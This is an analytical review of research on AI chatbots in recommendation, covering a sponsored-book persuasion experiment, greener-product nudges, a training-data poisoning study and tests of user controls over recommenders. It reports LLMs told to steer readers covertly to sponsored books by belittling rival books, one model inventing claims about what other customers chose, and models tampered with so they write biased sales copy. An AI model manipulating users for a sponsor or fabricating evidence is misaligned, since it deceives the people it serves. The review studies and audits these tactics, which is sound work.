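*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured choice, awareness and a form of regret in one experiment. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. Their software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books that people saw.

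Some participants used an ordinary search page that showed the sponsored books at the top, unlabelled. The others talked to one of five LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Qwen3 235B. After each request, the LLM searched the catalogue and got back five matching books, one of them sponsored.

In neutral chat, the sponsored book came first but the LLM used every book's original description. In persuasive chat, the researchers told the LLM to persuade people to pick the sponsored book. A third version added a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In a fourth, they told the LLM to persuade people and hide that it was doing so.

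| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any steering | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping after the researchers explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasive chat, label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
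| Persuasive chat, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Persuasive chat raised the rate by 34 percentage points over neutral chat, which differed only in what the LLM wrote, so the pitch led roughly a third of people to pick a sponsored book. That is almost twice the average lift with the Murakami novels. The five LLMs did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasive chat nearly tripled the rate on the search page, but the search page is a worse baseline because both the interface and the wording were different.

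Talking to a chatbot had little effect by itself. The 4.4-point difference between the search page and neutral chat could be due to chance.

#### Who noticed

Fewer than a quarter of the people in persuasive chat reported any steering. Those who did correctly named the books the LLM had promoted 80% of the time. Salvi and colleagues combine the two results into an accuracy score, in which anyone who reported no steering gets zero. The score was 3% for the search page, 4% for neutral chat, 18% for persuasive chat, 35% with the label and warning, and 10% with concealment.

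The low score with the label is hard to interpret. Participants had read that the chatbot would promote some products, and the promoted ones had labels, yet 60% reported no bias or steering. Some may have missed the label, as people did in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. Others may have seen it and decided that a chatbot that openly labels its advertisements isn't biased. Both groups could give the same answer, because the question was about their judgement of the chatbot. Asking "Which of these books had a sponsor?" would have shown who had read the label.

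Concealment made the LLM less persuasive but harder to detect. It still gained 14 points over neutral chat, and about the same share of people reported any steering as on the search page. A company worried about its reputation might well accept fewer sales to lower the risk of detection.

### Did people want the books?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between any two conditions. People who had used persuasive chat were about as confident as the others that the book was a good fit, and about as likely to say they would read it within a month.

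Salvi and colleagues infer that the LLMs really convinced people, because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money. The persuasion may have done participants no harm. All five books matched the reader's request and the sponsored one was chosen at random, so it was on average as suitable as the rest. People may have liked it as much as the book they would otherwise have chosen.

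The other possible explanation is that the sales pitch was still influencing participants, who decided whether to keep the book minutes after the LLM had praised it and before they had read a page. If the pitch made a dull book sound wonderful, they would keep it as often as a good one. The test rules out reluctant acceptance, but it can't show whether participants kept the book because it suited them or because the pitch had misled them.

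To do that, researchers would have to ask people again after they had read the books and compare their ratings with their expectations. Salvi and colleagues couldn't do this because a logistical problem kept them from delivering the eBooks, so they paid participants the books' price instead. Participants learned this only afterwards, so it can't have affected their choices.

The test also suggests that most people didn't care much about their choice. About two-thirds preferred $1 to a book that typically cost several times as much, and in a pilot study that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. People are probably easier to steer between books they would give up for a dollar than between laptops they are about to pay for.

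#### Regret after learning the truth

The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them reconsider. In all three versions of persuasive chat, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only people who had kept a book could give it up, so the drop was larger as a share of those people. In persuasive chat without a label, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to the cash, or about one in six. On the search page, 10 of about 133 did, or one in thirteen. A few people in each group switched from the cash to the book.

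Some of this regret may have little to do with the sales pitch. In neutral chat, where the LLM only put the sponsored book first, the share of people keeping the book fell by 3.2 points. The difference between that and 5.2 points could easily be due to chance. People may dislike learning that a chatbot had a sponsor. They had also just read that the experiment was about manipulation, which may have encouraged them to object.

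The fall was just as large among people who had seen the label and the warning. If people had learned everything that mattered from these, the explanation at the end should have surprised them less.

### Praising one book and neglecting the rest

To find out how the LLMs persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues compared how each LLM described sponsored books with how it described other books. They used three newer LLMs to classify the language in about 1,200 conversations, and on a sample, these labels agreed closely with those of two human researchers.

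In persuasive chat, the LLMs used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book, but rarely for the others. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes much more often, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them. They more often gave the other books warnings and flat, brief descriptions. Outright false claims in a book's favour were rare, though about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others.

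The best predictors of choosing a sponsored book were the LLM's warnings about the alternatives and its flat descriptions of them. Going from equal warnings about both kinds of book to warnings only about the alternatives was associated with a rise of 21 percentage points in the chance of choosing a sponsored book. The rise was 19 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 12 for personalised praise of the sponsored books. Superlatives had no significant association with choice. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion depended more on diminishing the alternatives than on enhancing the sponsored books.

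The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. If an LLM uses superlatives in nearly every conversation, there are hardly any conversations without them for comparison, so even a large effect would be hard to detect. The LLMs also chose their tactics in response to what people said. For example, it might be easier for an LLM to personalise its praise for someone who was already interested in the sponsored book. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign the tactics at random, so that the LLM only exaggerated its praise with some people and only neglected alternatives with others.

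The finding still matters for anyone checking these systems, because a reviewer who looks for false or exaggerated claims about the sponsored product could approve every sentence about it and not notice that another book got only half a line.

### Do labels work?

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 61.2% without the label and warning and 55.5% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, labels "do not significantly reduce persuasion", but this result doesn't prove that they have no effect.

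The standard error is 3.5 points, so the 95% interval for the effect runs from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. The label may therefore have removed more than a third of the 34-point lift, or none of it. Salvi and colleagues give a wider interval, from −15.2 to +3.8, which adjusts for the ten comparisons they made between conditions. They planned the experiment to detect effects of around 10 points, so it could easily miss a smaller but useful one.

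The two groups also took part in separate studies. One used persuasive chat without a label between 19 and 26 January 2026, and the other used it with a label between 9 and 11 February. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, so the participants were probably similar, but they weren't randomly assigned to the groups. Even a small difference between the groups could hide or exaggerate an effect of 5.7 points. The comparison between labelled and concealed persuasion doesn't have this problem because both were part of the February study.

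There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a label and a warning weren't enough to cancel out the effect of the sales pitch. Even if the label's true effect was at the favourable end of the wider interval, about 46% of people would still have chosen a sponsored book, compared with 27% in neutral chat.

One reason may be that the LLM could counter the label. Salvi and colleagues found that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which a banner on a search page can't do. The experiment combined the label with the warning, so it can't show whether either would work better alone. Nor can it show whether a more explicit label, such as "This shop earns more if you choose this book", would have been more effective.

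### Better books, worse books and higher prices

The sponsored books were picked at random, so people can't have chosen them more often just because they were better. Real sponsorship isn't random. A publisher might pay to reach only readers who are likely to enjoy its book, in which case promotion could be more effective and less harmful. It might also pay because the book doesn't sell on its merits. The experiment shows how far an LLM can shift choices between similar books, but not how often it could sell people something clearly unsuitable.

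Participants also didn't pay for the books, which cost between $2.99 and $10, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether promotion makes people overspend. ProMarket, an online publication about markets and competition, describes an experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting higher-quality products.

Repeated use could change the results in either direction. Readers may stop questioning the chatbot's recommendations after enjoying several books it suggested, or stop using it after buying several that disappoint them. Salvi and colleagues observed each participant for only one session, with a median length of about 11 minutes, so they could not test this.

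A better test of harm would promote a well-matched product to some people and a poorly matched one to others. Researchers could then check whether a label mainly makes people reject the poor match or makes them less likely to accept either product.

### Promoting greener products

Halimeh and colleagues controlled for fit by offering options that suited each person equally well. They asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. Participants stated their preferences, such as a dark roast or a pool, then saw four recommendations that matched those preferences on the same important features. Two of the four were more sustainable, with recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for each.

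When the explanations did not mention sustainability, 51% of people chose one of the greener options, about what chance would produce. The share was 54% when the explanation plainly mentioned the packaging or certificate, 69% when it emphasized benefits such as preserving the planet for future generations, and 67% when it stated that many other customers had chosen the product for this reason.

A sustainability certificate is a relevant reason for someone who cares about the environment to choose a hotel, but plainly mentioning it had little detectable effect on people's choices. Most of the change came from how the LLM presented it. Each group had only about 130 people, so a plain mention might still have raised the share of people choosing the greener hotel by up to about 15 points. People did rate explanations more highly when they plainly mentioned sustainability.

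The claims about other customers are a problem because the prompt included no figures on bookings or purchases. Halimeh and colleagues asked the LLM for a concrete observation about what similar guests "actually did", but gave it only the user's preferences and the item's features. In one explanation, the LLM wrote that many guests booking in the area had chosen a hotel for its certificate. The researchers checked the explanations for accuracy and found that 99% were supported, but they checked only the claims about packaging and certificates, so an explanation could pass even if the LLM had invented its claim about other guests.

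Many people would approve of the goal, and participants didn't have to give up any of their stated preferences. They also saw no prices, so the greener option didn't seem to cost more. But a made-up claim about popularity isn't a relevant reason, and a shop could use the same sentence to sell its most profitable coffee. An honest version would use real sales figures and leave the claim out when they didn't support it.

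### Nearly half of "users"

In *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tampered with the training data of four small LLMs so that the models wrote highly persuasive explanations for one target product and ordinary ones for everything else. They report that the biased explanations led close to 50% of users to change their choices. Someone could do this without the shop's knowledge, for instance by planting fake reviews in the data.

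In this experiment, GPT-3.5 simulated each shopper using purchase histories from Amazon. The only human participants were ten volunteers, who rated how persuasive some explanations were on a three-point scale so that the researchers could pick the LLM that agreed with them best. GPT-3.5 agreed best, but its recall was low. Recall is the share of the explanations given a certain rating by people that the LLM rated the same way. Averaged over the three ratings, it was only 50% for GPT-3.5, compared with the third expected from random guessing.

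The figure also lacks a baseline. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a shopper's history without the last purchase, then had it choose between that purchase and the target product. It chose the target 20% to 50% of the time. Choosing at random would have produced the target 50% of the time, and a sensible shopper should choose it less often, because the real customer had wanted the other product. The researchers report no results for the same choice with unbiased explanations, so we can't tell how many of these decisions the bias changed.

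Another test did compare the biased models with the original ones. GPT-3.5 ranked the models' explanations of ten products by persuasiveness. The target product's explanation ranked about where a random order would put it when the original models wrote it, and usually first or second when the biased models did. This is good evidence that tampering with training data can make an LLM write much more persuasive sales copy for one product, but the test didn't measure how many shoppers would buy it.

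### Possible remedies

Changing the LLM's instructions reduced persuasion among the book buyers the most. When the LLM used every book's original description, 27% chose a sponsored book instead of 61%, even though the sponsored book still came first. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals, restrict certain persuasive techniques, or submit their instructions and chatbots to independent audits.

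An auditor could use the researchers' comparison by having the assistant describe a product many times, with and without a sponsor, and checking whether the length, warnings or enthusiasm changed. Concealment makes this harder but not impossible. LLMs told to hide their intentions still wrote 29 more words about sponsored books than about the others, while in neutral chat there was almost no difference. The auditor must be able to switch the sponsorship on and off, so the company would have to cooperate or the law would have to require it to.

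Another option is for a shopping assistant to give balanced explanations that pair praise with criticism, as Balog and colleagues did with their film remarks. It could give each product similar space and mention at least one real drawback. In the book experiment, neutral chat came closest to this, but it offered equal treatment of the books rather than criticism, since a book's original description is usually written to sell it. None of the experiments with a sponsor tested explanations that had to include drawbacks. Such explanations would also need checking, because an LLM could follow the rule by giving the sponsored book a trivial flaw and its rival a serious one.

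Shoppers can also ask for a more even comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tests whether requesting a table helps when the operator's instructions gently steer the assistant towards a sponsored flight that costs about twice as much as the alternative. A request of about thirty tokens defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve LLMs. A table may help because it gives every option the same columns, which leaves less room to neglect one of them. But the paper tested LLMs rather than people, and shoppers who don't suspect steering have no reason to ask.

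Chen, Ma and colleagues had a second LLM rephrase requests before they reached the biased model. This cut the number of simulated users choosing the target product by 33% to 68%, depending on the model and type of product. Telling the biased model to avoid bias cut that number by about 10% at most. The rephrasing method is worth testing on people, though a shop that wanted biased explanations would be unlikely to install it.

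A warning might work better if it appeared only when the assistant was being one-sided. In the car experiment, highlighting doubtful numbers made people search again mainly when the LLM was wrong, whereas book buyers were warned before they saw any recommendations. Shoppers could instead see a warning next to a specific claim, for example that the assistant had described one laptop in detail but left out the battery life of the other two.

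This would require software that can recognise a sales tactic as it happens. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandao tested several ways of telling unsolicited recommendations from requested ones. They used 630 LLM-generated conversations, so the results may not carry over to real shops. An unsolicited recommendation is also only a rough sign of manipulation. The readers in persuasive chat had all asked for a book recommendation, so software that looked only for unsolicited ones would have missed most of the steering.

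## Hands-on tests of user control

LLMs let people use ordinary language to try to change what a recommender shows them. People can edit a natural-language profile, a readable text or list of interests that the system uses as its record of their tastes. They can also type a request, such as "no war films", or describe a whole feed and have the system build it.

Most studies of these controls measure whether people feel in control (perceived control), not how much the controls change the recommendations (steerability). But a control can look convincing and have almost no effect, as a test of editable profiles shows.

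### Editing a profile

Conventional recommenders usually store a person's tastes as a list of numbers that people can't interpret. In 2022, Radlinski and colleagues argued for profiles written in natural language in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*. If a profile wrongly says that someone dislikes horror films, that person can delete the statement, and the recommender can work from the corrected text.

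Ramos and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2024. One LLM summarises a person's reviews into a profile. A second LLM uses the profile and an item's title to predict how many stars that person would give the item. For films and television on Amazon, its typical error was 0.94 stars, nearly as low as the 0.93 of a conventional method that uses only ratings. Because the predictions are based on the profile, editing it should change what people are recommended.

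Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, got similar accuracy and then tested the effect of editing a user's profile. They wrote a profile for someone who likes romantic comedies, then replaced it with one for someone whose favourite genre is crime and mystery thrillers. The model predicted ratings under both profiles for 330 items, split equally between romance, action and crime.

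After the switch from romance to crime, predicted ratings rose by 0.09 stars for crime, 0.07 for action and 0.06 for romance. The differences between genres could be due to chance. Crime items moved up an average of four places out of 330, and their number in the top 50 went from 14 to 15, so a user who made this switch would have received almost the same list.

To see why, it helps to split each predicted rating into parts:

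predicted rating = overall average + profile effect + item effect + match between profile and item

Only the match between profile and item can give two people different lists. The profile effect is the same for every item, so it can't change their order, and the item effect is the same for every user. When Mamie and van den Bergh had the model rate 24 items for 25 real profiles, the match accounted for 4% of the variation in predicted ratings, rising to 16% when the model also received descriptions of the items.

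If the model predicts 4.1 stars for a romance and 4.0 for a thriller, and an edit adds 0.2 to both, the user appears easier to please but the romance still ranks first. As Mamie and van den Bergh put it, people control "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended".

They trace the problem to the training data, which paired each person only with items that person had chosen and reviewed. With no mismatched pairs to learn from, the model could predict well just by learning which people rate generously and which items are widely liked. The original accuracy test didn't expose this because it also ranked only items that people had reviewed.

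A harder test did expose it. For each of 200 users, the researchers mixed one item the user had reviewed with 99 the user had never interacted with, and had the model rank all 100. Random ranking would put the reviewed item at the 50th percentile on average. The profile model put it at the 54th, or the 51st when also given descriptions. Ranking by popularity, which gives everyone the same list, reached the 70th, and a conventional recommender trained to rank items reached the 81st.

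This test used one set of handwritten edits on one type of system, built on older language models, and involved no users. A recommender trained to rank items might respond to edits much better. Mamie and van den Bergh recommend that approach, though their conclusion also repeats the original claim that people can steer predictions by editing their profiles. The edits did change the predicted ratings, but they hardly changed the order of the items. Instagram already lets people edit a list of inferred interests. Before offering such a page, companies should check whether edits change the order of recommendations. They only need to run the recommender before and after an edit and compare the lists.

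### Making a request

CTRL-Rec, the request system built by Carroll and colleagues, adds a weighted term for the request to the usual score:

score(u, i, r) = usual score(u, i) + w × v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request, w is its weight and v is the estimate of how well the item satisfies it. The rest of the method calculates v quickly for tens of thousands of films.

Carroll and colleagues first had an LLM invent requests of ten kinds, including passing moods, lasting rules and logical conditions such as horror films from the 1990s without zombies. Another LLM then rated how well randomly chosen films fitted each request, from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the LLM gave each one, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 counted as 4.4. This produced 220,000 training examples.

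They then distilled these judgments into two faster models, meaning that they trained the models to reproduce them. One model turns a request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the estimate:

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

If each embedding had only two numbers, a request might be (0.9, 0.1), one film (0.8, 0.3) and another (0.1, 0.9). The first film scores 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75 and the second 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the first fits better. The system can store the films' embeddings in advance and calculate only one new embedding per request, which makes it fast enough to search the whole catalogue. If it could only reorder a shortlist, asking for "no war films" would do little for someone whose shortlist was nearly all war films.

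#### Nineteen film enthusiasts

Carroll and colleagues tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus a box for typed requests. The order varied, and each half-hour session included an interview.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Filters only | Filters and requests |
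|---|---|---|
| "It was easy to control my recommendations" | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| "This system allowed me to articulate preferences in an expressive way" | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| "I am satisfied with my recommendations" | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| "I had to put in a lot of effort to find recommendations I like" | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The gain in expression is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is also the least surprising, because a text box lets people express more than two filters do, even if the system ignores what they type. The evidence for the gains in control and satisfaction is weaker (p = 0.046 for both). Participants came from social media, university Slack channels and the researchers' own contacts, and they could easily tell which version was new, so some may have rated it higher to be encouraging.

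Participants marked 16% of films as interesting with the request box and 14% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improved satisfaction without reducing engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate reduction.

Participants had already watched 5% of the films recommended with the text box, compared with 15% without it, which also suggests that the box changed the lists. But the usual recommender favours films that resemble a person's past choices, so almost any departure from it would turn up fewer films they had already watched. The published measures don't include how well each list matched what the participant had typed. Carroll and colleagues examined steering separately, with simulated users.

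The study also provides little evidence about CTRL-Rec's main promise of balancing requests against past behaviour. The researchers ranked the films once by request and once by past behaviour, then combined the ranks with a weight of 0.995 on the request. If the two weights add up to 1, one place in the request ranking counts as much as 199 places in the past-behaviour ranking. Past behaviour then mainly affects the order of films that fit the request about equally well.

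That setting is reasonable for someone who has just asked for something, but participants tried no other. If a platform set the weight so low that past behaviour outweighed the request, people might feel less in control than they would without the box.

### Describing a whole feed

Users can describe a feed from scratch instead of requesting changes to an existing list. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview helps people do this. They asked 400 people in the United States to each describe a feed they would like. An LLM then filtered and ranked up to 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers build feeds.

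Everyone then described the feed a second time, using one of two methods assigned at random. Half wrote a new description, with advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. The others answered an LLM's questions about much the same things. The LLM asked one question at a time, suggested possible answers and had people rate how much each preference mattered. For example, when one participant wanted news about "my community", the LLM asked which area that meant, and the participant answered northeast Ohio.

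Participants saw their first and second feeds side by side, in random order, and rated 20 posts from each before choosing between them.

| | Second feed from an interview | Second feed from a new written description |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

The interview modestly improved people's feeds, and the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

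Written advice had no detectable effect. Many people barely changed their descriptions, and some couldn't tell the resulting feeds apart. Participants found this task slightly more frustrating than the interview. One said, "I didn't know what to write at first."

Some of the interview's benefit may have come from the detailed specification the LLM wrote afterwards, which included examples of posts that deserved high, middling and low scores. One participant's two sentences about unbiased news became a long set of rules on sources, tone and background. An LLM could have added many of those rules without asking the participant anything. To find out how much the questions mattered, researchers would need a third group in which the LLM expanded people's descriptions without interviewing them.

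People who had been through the interview also rated posts in their original feed lower than the other group rated posts in theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that answering the questions made interviewees more demanding. If so, interviewees may have preferred the new feed partly because they were disappointed with the old one.

More detail could also make a feed worse. Some people found the interview feed repetitive, and a *Star Wars* fan got posts unrelated to *Star Wars*. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for combinations that few posts matched. The system then filled the feed with posts that met a less important preference.

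### Wanting control without knowing what to ask for

Popowski and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an articulation gap. People want control over their feeds, but they don't foresee the decisions involved, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of lighthearted humour. The researchers link this to two findings from psychology. People tend to think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and they plan for things going well rather than for awkward cases.

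Rating scales can show that people find something hard to express, but interviews are better at showing why. In *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), 15 Bluesky users, nearly all of them academics, built feeds and used them for a median of 11 days. They described a feed in a few sentences, and the system turned the description into editable lists of sources and of topics to include or limit.

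One participant kept seeing posts that promoted some new tool but weren't quite advertisements, and couldn't define what was wrong with them. Another compared the task to a judge's famous remark about pornography, "I know it when I see it." A third wanted to see less about a political conflict because it affected their mental health, but didn't want to type this into the text box because doing so felt wrong when other people had to live through the conflict.

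Many people also didn't want to spend much effort on their feeds. Four of the 15 put considerable effort into refining them and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with their first attempt and made few changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either stopped using it or built another. "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control," said one participant, who wanted the system to learn from their behaviour as well. Others were relieved that it didn't learn this way, because they could like a friend's post without worrying that it would affect what appeared next.

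#### Buttons, keywords and topics

People can also express preferences without writing a description. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) compared three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed, all using the same ranking procedure. The simplest had buttons on each post for seeing more or less of something. The second added keyword filters, typed requests and a visible list of preferences. The third also added clickable topics within posts, numerical weights and explanations of why each post had appeared. Ten people tried all three while thinking aloud.

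Buttons let people judge a post without giving a reason. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system treated this as a dislike of art and design. Keywords let people give a reason, but they worked only if the relevant posts contained the chosen word. One participant who wanted physics papers pointed out that a post about one might not include the phrase "quantum physics". Clickable topics were more useful. When a post was labelled with both "Elon Musk" and "podcasts", a participant could ask for more of one and less of the other.

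Extra controls didn't always require extra effort. Four of the ten participants found one of the simpler sets more demanding than a fuller one, partly because mistakes were harder to fix. When all the controls were available, nine people still used the buttons and only four typed a request. The group was small, and most participants worked or studied in science and technology. Everyone also tried the simplest controls first, so practice may have influenced these comparisons.

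None of the three sets let people ask for variety, which six participants wanted. One wanted about a tenth of the feed to ignore their preferences. A system that scores each post separately can't easily provide variety, because whether another food post is welcome depends on how many are already in the feed. Carroll and colleagues report the same limitation, as do Popowski and colleagues, so although "half comedies, half documentaries" is easy to type, none of the three systems can handle that request.

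#### Preferences that form along the way

People may also work out what they want only by using the system. In *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems*, Yun and Lim (2025) followed 12 people who used ChatGPT to get music recommendations for three weeks. In the first week, participants tried different approaches, such as naming five favourite songs, sharing a photo that captured a mood, or asking for music they would probably dislike. They then chose an approach to use in the second week and revised it for the third.

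Yun and Lim report that this helped people clarify needs they hadn't put into words and understand their own taste in music. But no comparison group used an ordinary music service, so some of what participants learned about their taste may have come from keeping a diary about the music they heard for three weeks.

If preferences form during the conversation, a recommender can match someone's request partly by influencing what they ask for. In the feed interviews, participants often repeated the LLM's suggestions and sometimes copied and pasted them. That may be harmless when the interviewer has nothing to sell, but a shop's chatbot could use the same questions to lead customers towards requirements that only its most profitable product meets, and then appear to have followed their wishes exactly.

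### Noticing whether a control works

After people ask a recommender for a change, they need to find out whether it had any effect. Goyal and colleagues found that participants usually discovered problems by reading the feed rather than by inspecting the controls. Six noticed that the system had overreacted, including one who had marked a handful of food posts as interesting and got a feed full of food. Five ran small experiments, such as changing a preference and refreshing the feed.

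These experiments are easy to misread because a participant's sense of control can fall even when the control works. One participant accidentally pressed "rarely show" on the wrong post. When the post they had meant to hide came back, they thought the system was ignoring them and said they would give up if this happened about twice more.

The fullest set of controls made such mistakes easier to find. It ranked a saved pool of posts by fixed rules, so it could calculate what each preference did. One participant saw that a filter matched no posts and said that without this information they would have kept adding filters. People rejected detailed numbers on every post but liked overall figures, such as the share of posts their filters were hiding.

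People can also ask a system that accepts ordinary language for things it cannot do, because a text box, unlike a menu, doesn't show which options exist. One Bonsai user asked for posts from people living nearby. The system had no data on where anyone lived but suggested content anyway, and the user found the resulting feed overwhelming.

To check whether Bonsai followed instructions in general, El Malki and colleagues had seven people compare posts with the descriptions behind 14 of the feeds. The raters judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% as ones the system should have excluded. The feeds mostly fitted their descriptions, but this doesn't measure steerability. A physicist who mainly follows other physicists would see plenty of relevant posts without describing a feed, so researchers would also need to rate a feed built without the description for comparison.

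Researchers can study people's reactions to controls even when the controls have no effect. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a clickable mock-up that resembled TikTok. It had sliders for how much the app should rely on data such as search history or friends' activity, and for how much random content to mix in. An icon on each video indicated which data had supposedly led the app to recommend it.

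The mock-up had no working recommender, so moving a slider couldn't produce better recommendations. Some participants still praised the icons for making their adjustments feel tangible, but they were judging what they imagined the controls would do. Testing a mock-up is a sensible way to learn which controls people would like, but it can't show whether those controls would work. Mixing in random content was a joint favourite, with seven votes.

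El Malki and colleagues warn that platforms could exploit this gap through "user agency theatre", features that seem to give users control but make little practical difference. Ratings of perceived control can't detect this, because the features would be designed to raise them.

### Testing with a dummy control

A dummy control looks real but ignores what people ask for. In 2018, Vaccaro and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Control* that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. They called this a placebo effect. When the feed didn't match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, even if the settings had worked at random.

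To test for this in an LLM-based recommender, researchers could randomly assign people to a working request box, a dummy box or no box. The dummy has to change the list somehow, or people will see at once that it is broken. One solution is to apply a different participant's request. The list then changes about as much as it would with a working box, but not in the direction the person asked for. Two comparisons separate the effects:

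placebo effect = rating with the dummy box − rating with no box

effect of a working control = rating with the working box − rating with the dummy box

In the CTRL-Rec study, ratings of control rose from 4.4 to 5.4 when people had a request box. If a dummy box that ignored requests had scored 5.1, then 0.7 points of the gain would have come from merely having a box and 0.3 from the system acting on the requests.

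Researchers should also measure steerability by asking people to judge how many items in a list fit the request, without telling them which box produced it. Suppose six of ten films fit with the working box and two of ten with the dummy, but both groups feel equally in control. Then the box works well but its users can't tell, and they might be just as happy if the company quietly turned it off.

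The result will probably depend on what people ask for. People can easily see whether a list contains films from the 1970s, but it is much harder to judge whether it contains "films that will make me think". A dummy should be most convincing for vague requests, where LLMs also seem most useful. A good test would include both specific and vague requests, and researchers would need to tell participants about the dummy afterwards.

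None of the studies with participants included a dummy control, so none can rule out a placebo effect on perceived control. Carroll and colleagues compared a request box with no box, so they cannot separate a placebo effect from the effect of a working box. Goyal and colleagues kept the ranking procedure the same, but their sets of controls differed in both appearance and function. El Malki and colleagues and Yun and Lim had no comparison condition, and Wu and colleagues had no working controls to compare with their mock-up.

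Popowski and colleagues came closest. People who wrote a second description also got a new feed but didn't clearly prefer it, so a second attempt alone isn't enough to make people think a feed has improved. The interview may still have raised expectations more than writing did. It took longer, and people rated their own success at the task higher afterwards (17.1 against 15.1 on a 20-point scale). Interviewees may also have recognised which feed came from their answers and favoured it because they had worked harder on it. Researchers could rule out these effects by interviewing everyone, then secretly building some people's second feed from their original description and checking whether they still preferred it.

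## Evidence from systems in public use

Companies that run recommenders can test controls and chatbots on millions of people who use their own accounts and often spend their own money. But companies mostly record what people watch, click and buy. They rarely ask whether people understood a recommendation or felt in control. Outsiders usually can't repeat these tests.

### What happens when someone edits Instagram's list

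Editing a profile can have almost no effect on the order of recommendations, as Mamie and van den Bergh found with their rating model. *CLEAR*, Meta's paper on the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm page, explains how Instagram tries to avoid this.

When someone adds "painting" to their list of interests, Instagram checks the text against its policies and stores it separately from the interests its language model has inferred. It then looks for painting videos using text search, embedding comparisons and a generative model. If the person has responded to painting posts before, it also looks for videos that appeal to the same audience. A filter removes anything off topic, and the remaining videos join the ordinary candidates.

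When Instagram ranks the candidates, it gives the painting videos a temporary bonus so that they can compete with videos on subjects the person has watched for years. It can also reserve a few of the top places for them. Instagram also counts how many painting videos the person has seen recently. It holds back further ones when the count is high and looks for new ones when it is low, which should prevent one edit from filling the feed with paintings.

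#### Are the interests right?

Meta had 393 users rate 7,261 of the interests on their lists, and they judged about 88.5% to be accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% were things they had viewed but weren't interested in, 29% were passing interests and 21% had never been interests. That 41% is about one in twenty of all the interests rated. A system that learns from behaviour will often mistake viewing for interest, because people also watch things they don't care about.

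The 88.5% is hard to judge without a comparison. Broad interests such as food or travel suit almost everyone, so people might also accept many entries on a stranger's list. The figure also covers only the interests that were shown.

#### Does the feed change?

Among people who watched more than ten videos after adding new interests, the average user got at least one matching video that day for 79.6% of those interests. However, someone who watches a hundred videos might see a painting without asking for one. To measure the effect of the edit, Meta randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with more and more of the special treatment removed.

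| Removed, in this order | Fall in new interests matched the same day |
|---|---|
| Ranking bonuses | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top places | 11.1 points |
| Searches for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| Everything | 33.5 points |

More than half of the apparent response to edits would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because people often add interests that already appear in their feeds. If the randomised test had measured the same thing as the 79.6% figure, about 46% of new interests would have got a match with no special treatment. This estimate is approximate because the test used a slightly narrower definition. The remaining effect is large and appears quickly, with each of the three layers accounting for 12 to 13 points within the first 16 videos.

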